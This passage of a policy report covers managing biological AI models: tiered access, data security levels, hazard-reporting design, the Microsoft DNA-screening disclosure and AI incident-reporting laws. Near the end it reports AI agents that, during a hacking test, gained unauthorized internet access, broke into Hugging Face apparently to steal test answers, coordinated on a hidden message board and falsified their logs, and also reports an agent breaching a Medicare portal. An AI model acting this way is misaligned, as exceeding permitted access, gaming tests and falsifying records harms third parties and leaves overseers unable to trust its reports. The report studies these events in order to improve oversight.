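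Universities could review projects that no funder has asked about. Under the July policy, institutions with federal life sciences funding have until mid-January 2027 to set up a review committee of at least five people with relevant life sciences expertise. The policy doesn't require any of them to understand AI. The National Academies workshop *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) grew out of a related concern that earlier dual-use policies focused on physical laboratory work and gave little help in judging computational studies.

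Some institutions have gone further than the government requires. Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025) required prior approval for purely computational work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins if researchers could reasonably expect a harmful outcome. Because this rule depends on a list of organisms, it might not cover a broad genome model like Evo 2. University committees also have a conflict of interest because they review colleagues whose grants and publications benefit the institution.

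*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that most journals require authors to make data and tools openly available. Editors could instead accept controlled access, as *Science* did for a Microsoft study of weaknesses in DNA screening software. But journals often get involved too late to affect a model's release. Evo 2's developers, for example, released its weights in February 2025, when their paper was still a preprint.

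A hosting site can act when a model is released, whatever country the developer is in. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence. It could also ask developers for a risk assessment before publishing certain biological models. It would need experts to read the assessments, though, and developers who disliked the rule could use another site.

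None of these bodies covers every developer. A funder's condition would probably be most effective for university models, because it applies before anyone can download the weights. Only a law would also cover privately funded laboratories.

### Managed access

Managed access means giving a tool only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Carter and Butchello propose stricter checks for riskier models and for users who want the whole model rather than access through the developer's servers.

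| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: Low | A broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: Medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason to need it | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
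| 4: High | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on variants | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same users, if they have a reason to need it |

An institutional email address may be enough for the lightest check. Users who must give a reason might also join a video call or show official identification, and point to their publications. For the strictest check, the developer might read a grant document or contact one of the user's colleagues who knows about the project.

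At launch, Evo 2 seems to have fit level 2. Under the framework, anyone could have used it on a server, but only people with a verified affiliation could have downloaded the weights. Its developers instead made the weights available to everyone.

The requirements for server access are lower because the host keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual use. A licence can forbid people with the full model to share it, but it can't retrieve a leaked copy. Withholding only the weights may not be enough, because someone with the code, the training data and enough computing power could build an equivalent model. In the survey, 46% of developers' models came with open training data, twice the share with open weights.

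Managed access still depends on assigning the right risk level. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established way to do this and many developers lack the expertise. They suggest starting with how someone might misuse the tool, then considering a higher level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Testing would help confirm the choice, particularly between level 2 and level 3, the first level at which server access is restricted.

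### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another approach is to control the data that a dangerous model would need. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from each kind of data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None |
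| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access and usage logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence in viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known natural viruses, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

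At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their code there and take away only results that had passed a check. They could not export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but not to train large AI models, which would need much more computing power.

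The scheme would apply only to new data, because public data would be hard to withdraw. It would therefore do little about models trained on existing viral genomes. It could do more about detailed measurements of how mutations change a virus. These measurements are expensive to produce, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect them to be especially useful for dangerous capabilities, though they acknowledge that this is an assumption. Some models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and if such models generalize well enough, the levels would need revising.

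BDL-1 is also broader than the proposal's stated aim of restricting a narrow subset of data, because it could include new sequences from ordinary plant and animal viruses. The burden might still be small, since developers trained 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey on data from GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that already requires registration. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing matters most.

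Under one proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal. Appealing is difficult under the current system for human genetic data, where requests can take months. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

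Data controls could make some testing less urgent. If nobody could easily get the data needed to restore a model's missing abilities, developers could publish its weights with less risk. But this would work only if other countries with major laboratories adopted similar rules, since one open copy of the data would be enough to restore those abilities.

### Cost, openness and fairness

Small laboratories would find these schemes hardest to run. Developers told Carter and Butchello about hosting bills, legal fees for licences and the staff time needed to check users. When a student graduates, a university group might also lose the only person who knows how the system works. The proposed answer is for funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and for a shared platform to check users for many models. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want Congress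 to fund a secure system that small laboratories could use.

US national laboratories have the computers and the experience to run a shared platform, but foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to use one run by the US government. One person interviewed for the NTI paper said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

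Restrictions can also slow down science, because other researchers need a model's code, data and weights to check its results and improve on it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, one of the RAND team behind the roadmap, proposes paying for large new biological datasets while restricting only those most open to misuse. Carter and Butchello would treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access. They also argue that many biologists can't use an open model because they lack the computers or coding skills to run it. A simple website for running the model could help more of them than a download would, although it would be less useful to someone who wants to change the model.

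Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. A scientist at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications and no institutional email address, yet have an urgent reason to study a local outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform that gives broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. CEPI also helped run a discussion of biosecurity and equity at a conference in Kigali in July 2025, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025).

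A funder like CEPI has an advantage here because it already knows many of the scientists it works with and can vouch for them without relying on their university's reputation. Scientists outside its network would still need another way to get access. Some of the people interviewed for the NTI paper wanted flexible criteria, free or cheap access for every legitimate user, and decisions made by a person rather than an automated check. Those measures would make access fairer but add to the staff costs that small laboratories already struggle to meet.

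## What would a hazard report contain, and where would it go?

Access rules and pre-release tests both depend on an estimate of what a model can do. A scientist who downloaded the model for ordinary research may be the first to discover that the estimate is wrong. A hazard reporting system would give her somewhere to report this, but it couldn't simply copy the systems that other industries use for accidents.

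People usually notice an accident because of the damage, but a hazard has harmed nobody, so someone has to find it by testing and then persuade others that it matters. Wei and Heim expect that only outside experts will be able to discover some AI hazards, and suggest that these experts may need a different reporting channel from ordinary users.

The report itself may also be dangerous. A scientist who describes a model's unexpected ability, and how she drew it out, may create an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm, whereas a pilot's description of a near miss gives little help to a saboteur. Public collections of AI failures face this problem less often because they mostly record things that have already happened. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the best-known collection, the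 AI Incident Database, had more than 2,000 reports but did not track anticipated risks.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and identified seven choices that the designer of any system has to make. Their framework is for general-purpose AI. Applied to hazards in scientific models, it points to these choices:

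| Choice | Options | Best fit for scientific models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside experts, employees, companies or governments, reporting to a company, a private body or an agency | Outside scientists, employees and developers, reporting to an expert body that is not a regulator |
| Type of event | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security together |
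| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Everything short of harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary for outsiders, compulsory for developers in a few defined cases |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, investigation or penalties | Investigation, then sharing with those who can act, then a public summary |

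One reporting system can seldom serve both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer bad news to a body that may fine them. Learning is the better goal here because most developers of biological models are university groups, and a hazard has no victim to compensate. Regulators can still run a separate system for misconduct.

For the same reason, it is better to send reports to a body without the power to punish. NASA runs the main confidential reporting system for American aviation, but a different agency regulates the airlines. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. The body also has to be easy to find. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. For a scientist, the nearest equivalent of the shop is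 the site where she downloaded the model, so hosting sites should forward the reports they receive to that body.

Many industries separate safety reports, which cover harm that a system does to the outside world, from security reports, which cover attacks on the system by outsiders. This separation would be awkward for a biological model. Someone who restores an ability that the developers removed defeats a safeguard, which is a security problem, and endangers people outside the system, which is a safety problem. Violations of rights, such as discrimination by a medical model, need different experts and could be reported elsewhere.

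In biology, reporting cannot wait until harm occurs, so the system has to accept reports of hazards, hazardous situations and near misses. The form should ask which of the three the report describes, because a developer can still remove a dangerous ability from an unreleased model but not from weights that people have downloaded.

Nobody can require an outside scientist to report a hazard she had no duty to look for. A government could require developers to report hazards, but the rule would have to be precise. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. If reporting is voluntary, companies may ignore it. A railway version of NASA's reporting system attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

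Confidential reports work better than anonymous ones for hazards because the recipient will almost always have technical questions for the reporter. An anonymous channel is still worth having for employees who would otherwise stay silent.

### Borrowing from drug safety

Regulators learn about many side effects of medicines through adverse event reports from manufacturers, doctors and patients. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. The main developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Everyone else could voluntarily report these events as well as less serious problems.

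Gailmard and colleagues want the compulsory list to start short because a broad one would give officials too many trivial reports. Officials would revise the list regularly. Reports would go through existing systems where possible, so a fault in an AI medical device would be reported to the Food and Drug Administration. Agencies would share the reports they received, and researchers would have access to anonymized data.

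Voluntary reporting would work for hazards, but compulsory reporting would need adapting because a hazard report has no event to trigger it. Gailmard and colleagues consider it an advantage of adverse event reports that they begin with something that has happened, which leaves a company less discretion. One substitute trigger would be a test result that contradicts a safety claim the developer has published, since the claim is on record and other people can repeat the test. But this rule could discourage developers from publishing safety claims, and very few developers of biological models publish a risk assessment already. The rule would therefore work only if developers also had to state what they tested and found.

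A single hazard report can be enough to show that a hazard exists if someone else can reproduce the result. Adverse event reports are harder to interpret, because ten complaints about a model mean little unless officials know how many people use it, and nobody knows this for a model with open weights.

### An invented report, step by step

Suppose a university group studies a virus that damages tomatoes and is harmless to people. The group uses an open-weight protein model whose developers left viruses out of the training data. According to the documentation, the model is no better than chance at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but the group finds that it is much better than chance.

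The group does not go on to test viruses that infect people. The tomato result already shows that the documentation is wrong, and further tests would produce more dangerous knowledge. It fills in a form:

| Field | The group's entry | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Name, university and telephone number; do not pass on the name | To ask questions |
| Model | Name, version and a digital fingerprint of the file | To test the same file |
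| Developer's claim | No better than chance on viral proteins | To see what is in dispute |
| Finding | Rank correlation of 0.45 with published measurements of 600 mutations | To judge the size of the ability |
| Checks | Same result in three runs; 0.04 from a copy of the model with random weights | To rule out a mistake in the method |
| Availability | Open weights, 20,000 downloads, six known derived models | To see who needs a warning and whether a recall is possible |
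| Skill and equipment | One graduate student, two days, one workstation | To estimate how many people could do the same |
| Who else knows | Four colleagues; a conference abstract is due in ten weeks | To see how long the matter can stay confidential |
| Sensitive details | Available by secure transfer | To keep the method out of the form |

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: good information security, technical competence, the capacity to act, and independence. In the United States, CAISI has technical staff and is not a regulator, but its resources are small (its predecessor's budget was $10 million in 2024). Another candidate is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that wants to help AI developers warn the right people before they publish. Scientists in other countries might trust IBBIS more than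 they would a US agency, but it could not compel anyone to act.

**Triage.** The recipient's biologists repeat the test on the tomato virus and get the same result. They then ask how much the model adds to what people can already do. If a free specialized tool scores 0.5 on the same measurements, the developers made a false claim but the danger has hardly grown. If the best public tool scores 0.2, the case is urgent. In this example, the best public tool scores 0.35, so the recipient treats the hazard as real but moderate.

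**Warning the developers.** The recipient sends the details to the model's developers and gives them a week to respond. It then tells the makers of the six derived models, which may have inherited the ability, that the original claim is unreliable and how to check their own models with the tomato data. This notice is shorter than the one to the original developers because telling more people makes a leak more likely. For a popular base model such as ESM 2, from which developers have made dozens of others, sending a confidential notice to every maker would be close to publishing it.

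Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute information should receive it. This would reward participation and limit how many people know about a hazard. But the maker of a derived model may have nothing to contribute and still need the warning.

**Responding.** The developers can take the file off the hosting site, but they cannot restrict the 20,000 copies that others already have. If the model ran only on their own servers, they could restrict it the same day. The developers can also correct the documentation, so that nobody else relies on the false claim, and change how they choose training data for their next model. Anyone who runs a derived model on a server can restrict access to it.

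The recipient of a hazard report could use it to strengthen other defences, mainly DNA screening. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and separately check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Existing software should usually recognize a viral protein with a few mutations, because its sequence is still close to the original. Designs with unfamiliar sequences are harder to catch, and *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for also screening orders by what the sequence would do. The recipient could tell suppliers, in confidence, what kind of design the model makes easier so that they can test their software.

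This defence has limits. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* reports that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the subject full-time. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening system but predicts that progress in protein design will gradually make screening less effective.

In coordinated disclosure, the people who know about a flaw usually keep it confidential until a fix is ready. No fix will reach the downloaded copies, so the recipient needs another way to decide when to publish a summary. It could wait until the main suppliers have checked their software, for up to six months. The summary would name the model, correct the claim and describe the response, but leave out the method. The delay would make the group miss its conference deadline. If this happened often, academics would have a reason not to report, so the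 recipient should tell them quickly what they may publish.

### How Microsoft handled a real case

The best precedent concerns a flaw in DNA suppliers' screening software. In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that the software missed some proteins that AI tools had redesigned. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the full study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* two years later.

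In a Microsoft Research podcast, members of the team say they initially approached two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and shared an early paper with only a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a US biosecurity official at the workshop advised against distributing the paper. The researchers then formed a response group modelled on the emergency teams that deal with software flaws.

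The first fix took a week or two but was developed for a single toxin, so the group extended the tests to 72 proteins and worked on broader patches. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the confidential work took ten months. In about July 2024, the group told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The consortium is an industry body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries. A preprint followed in December, and suppliers outside the consortium may not have learned of the problem until then.

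Before the patches, detection varied widely between tools. Afterwards, the tools together caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* also reports that they still missed a small fraction. The researchers made none of the proteins and relied on computer predictions of which ones would work, so the real danger from the missed 3% is unknown. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a harder follow-up test, in which two of the four patched tools did well without further changes and the other two improved after upgrades.

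Wittmann estimates that deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years, much longer than the first fix. Some advisers wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others feared that the details would help attackers. The team withheld the most sensitive material from its manuscript, and the journal's reviewers asked the team to restore some of it.

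The team arranged for IBBIS to control access to the sensitive material. The team sorted the material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had flagged, and the computer code. Scientists requesting any of it must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Rejected applicants get the reasons and can respond. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The terms allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

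For each piece of information, the team asked whether publishing it would make harm easier than public tools already did. This let the team restore much of what the preprint had left out. The openness helped, because scientists who had signed the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments found the concrete data more convincing than earlier warnings.

The case was easier than the invented one because a limited number of companies controlled the software that needed fixing. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a coauthor, would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months because the AI design tools the team used are now out of date. A permanent reporting system could speed up the next case by settling the tiers, the committee and the access rules in advance.

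### Protecting people who report

Wittmann and Horvitz had the support of a large company, but a graduate student who finds a similar flaw may worry that the developer will sue her or that her supervisor will object. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified and facing reprisal is one of the main reasons people don't report incidents, even when a system is anonymous. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

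NASA's aviation reporting system removes names from reports, and the regulator generally can't use them to punish the reporter. Reporting systems closer to AI offer less protection. Gailmard and colleagues found no liability protection for people who report software flaws to the coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and no formal protection for those who report to the AI Incident Database.

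One proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from penalties if they report promptly and openly. It would not cover wilful negligence or misconduct, because otherwise a company could knowingly release a dangerous model and then report it to gain immunity.

An outside scientist needs protection from the developer as well as from the government. If a model's licence forbids attempts to get around its safeguards, the developer could sue a scientist who showed that the safeguards don't work. A law could protect anyone who had legitimate access to the model, tested no more than was necessary to show the problem, reported it promptly and kept the details confidential for an agreed period. It would cover the tomato group, but not someone who tested dozens of human viruses and posted the results online.

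Employees mainly need protection against dismissal. This is difficult to enforce, because a company can say it dismissed someone for mishandling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI gave that reason for firing the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, and the three dispute it. An employee would be in a stronger position if the law named a body that staff may contact, whatever their contracts say.

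### A store of hazards as a target

A collection of reports on unresolved hazards would be useful to people who want to misuse the models. A report of an ordinary software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers as users install the fix, but a report about an open-weight model could remain useful for as long as people have copies of the model. The most dangerous reports would therefore accumulate in the collection.

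The recipient could reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping the form on its main system and the sensitive details on a computer with no internet connection, then deleting those details when nobody needs them for further checks. Epoch AI similarly publishes the database from its survey of biological models without the information on safeguards, which it gives to people who show a legitimate interest.

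The reports could also be divided among several bodies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that biosecurity and cyber security agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. A thief who broke into one agency's system would get only some of the reports, but there would be more systems to defend, and the agencies might not notice when they held reports of the same weakness. Cyber security reporting in the United States is already divided among 22 federal agencies, which impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A shared index listing only the model, the date and the general type of hazard would let the agencies spot connections without exchanging the details. The index would also need protection, since an attacker could use it to choose which models to examine.

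## Which reporting duties exist, and what have they brought to light?

Governments have begun to require some reports after release, but mostly about serious harm that has already happened. As of December 2026, developers of the largest general-purpose models have reporting duties under California law and the EU's AI Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state that has enacted such a law. These laws would rarely require anyone to report a hazard in a scientific model.

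### What the laws require

California's reporting duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The governor has signed the amendment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute has summarized those deadlines.

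| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents |
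| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Deadline if an incident puts people in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
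| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
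- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last of these can happen without harm. The most relevant to biology is catastrophic risk, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report an attack that was meant to kill thousands but injured three people.

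New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than its length suggests, because it can start before the developer is certain that an incident occurred. Suppose a developer sees signs of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If the first signs are enough for that, the report is due on 4 March. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If discovery means confirmation, the report is due on 4 April.

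In both states, every developer of a frontier model must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties for not reporting. A well-funded start-up with less revenue could therefore train a very large model and face no fine under either law for failing to report.

The reports also differ in how detailed they must be. California's form requires the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The EU's Code requires much more, including the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and what the company did to correct it. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report them.

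### Three invented cases

None of the following cases would count as a reportable incident under any of these laws, although all three could reveal a serious danger.

Suppose a user gets past the safeguards of a leading general-purpose model and obtains hazardous biological help, but does nothing with it. In California and New York this is not a critical safety incident, because nobody stole the weights, lost control of the model or suffered harm, and the user, not the model, did the deceiving. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires an outcome, such as death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice may still have to update the safety report it files with the AI Office if the jailbreak undermines its claim that the risk is acceptable.

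The American laws prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. The company could keep quiet about the jailbreak, but continuing to claim publicly that nobody could get such help would be risky.

The group from the earlier example finds that a university's open-weight protein model predicts mutations in a tomato virus much better than its documentation claims. The university is not a frontier developer under the American definition, because specialised biological models fall far below the definition's computing threshold. New York also exempts academic research at the state's own universities. The EU's reporting duty would apply only if the model were general-purpose and posed systemic risk.

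California encourages frontier developers to voluntarily report critical safety incidents involving smaller models. The state's reporting portal is also open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the group could submit its finding there. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Suppose a drug company uses an agent, built on a frontier model, to run a laboratory robot. The agent confuses two samples and sends a live pathogen to a bench meant for harmless material, but a technician reads the label before opening the tube. Nobody is hurt, so the model's developer has nothing to report under these laws. The drug company has no duty under them either, because it did not develop the model. It may have to report the near miss under biosafety rules, but that report would go to people who oversee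 the pathogen and might never reach anyone who oversees the model.

If the technician had become seriously ill, the incident could have been reportable in the EU, where serious harm to one person's health can count. In California and New York, an injury to one person is reportable only if it results from unauthorized access to the model's weights or loss of control of the model, and an agent's ordinary mistake probably involves neither.

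### What employees and evaluators may report

California partly makes up for these gaps by protecting staff who report dangers. A company may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. An employee who knew about the jailbreak might therefore be free to report it even though the company had no duty to. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

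The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators are not protected from retaliation. Evaluators are also not on the list of people to whom staff may safely disclose information. This part of the law would therefore not, by itself, protect the kind of conversation with METR that is in dispute at OpenAI.

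### Voluntary channels

Companies can share more than the law requires. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to exchange information about risks to national security and public safety. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security
- threats involving unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them
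- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The invented jailbreak would fit this agreement well, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's. The Future of Life Institute found no clear public information on how the companies have implemented the agreement or how much they use it. The university in the second example isn't a member, so it might not receive a warning about its own model.

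Some developers have also promised to tell governments about dangerous capabilities. In late 2025, the institute found that Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic safety standard. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. These promises are closer to hazard reporting than the laws are, because they can apply before any harm occurs. However, the developer decides whether a model meets the condition.

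The most visible voluntary channel is the threat report, in which a company describes people it has caught misusing its models and how it responded. OpenAI published eight between February 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic published two in 2025. OpenAI's reports describe influence campaigns, malware and the accounts it banned. They are useful evidence of how people misuse models, but readers can't tell how many cases the company missed or chose to leave out. Developers of open-weight models cannot write such reports about downloaded copies.

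Developers also invite outsiders to report flaws, sometimes for money. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, which keeps dangerous methods from spreading but also means the public doesn't learn what they found. California requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but does not require them to disclose how many warnings they receive.

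China requires providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute notes that this duty isn't directly tied to catastrophic risks. One Chinese developer, Z.ai, told the institute that it had set up a 24-hour line to government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

### What has come out so far

No official figures yet show how many reports California has received. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce a summary each year from 1 January 2027, and New York's first summary will follow a year later. Officials in both states must anonymize and combine the information about incidents. New York's office can also include recommended changes to the law and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. If California has received just one or two reports, officials may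 be able to say very little without identifying the company.

The reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials would share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. Secrecy is reasonable for details that could help an attacker, but it makes it hard to see whether companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

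The public has learned mainly from cases in which AI agents broke into computer systems. These cases show how long information can take to come out and how much disclosure depends on the company's choices. They are not scientific hazards, and they provide no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The best-documented case began at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when AI agents taking a test of hacking ability gained unauthorized internet access and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

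KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The victim of a break-in can raise the alarm even if the company responsible has noticed nothing. But if no one had yet misused a model's biological capability, there would be no victim to raise the alarm.

At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The false logs look like the deception described in the law, but a report would also require a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the behaviour began in a test. It is debatable whether those conditions were met, and the developer makes the first judgement. A spokesperson for the emergency office said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

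OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and let outsiders investigate, but it limited what they could examine. The investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore got a detailed account of what the agents did but learned much less about what the company knew and when it knew it.

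Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI disclosed more than the law required. But without knowing how many cases OpenAI found in total, readers can't tell whether the 19 are typical. Comparing companies by the number of cases they publish would also be unfair, because a company that published none would look safest.

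In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A gap of roughly two to four months is far longer than any deadline in California, New York or the EU. But the deadlines apply only to events the laws cover, and on the published facts, the Medicare breach would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California or New York because it caused no known death or injury. Even if it had counted, the report would have gone to US state officials, whom these laws would not have required to tell Australia.

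Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They identified cross-border information exchange as a particularly evident gap.

### Attempts to widen the duties

The break-ins led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California in August to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

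On 18 November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also argue that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

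It is hard to decide how far to lower the threshold. People find minor jailbreaks constantly, so if every one had to be reported, the few that matter would be hard to pick out. A duty limited to jailbreaks that cause injury would miss the invented biological case. Lawmakers could instead require a report when someone repeatedly obtains help that the developer's own policy classes as too dangerous to give. That rule still wouldn't cover university models unless lawmakers also changed who has to report.

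### GovAI's recommendations for Europe

The most specific proposals for biology concern the EU. In October 2026, the research organization GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which makes nine recommendations. The paper argues that current rules leave developers considerable freedom in how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office.

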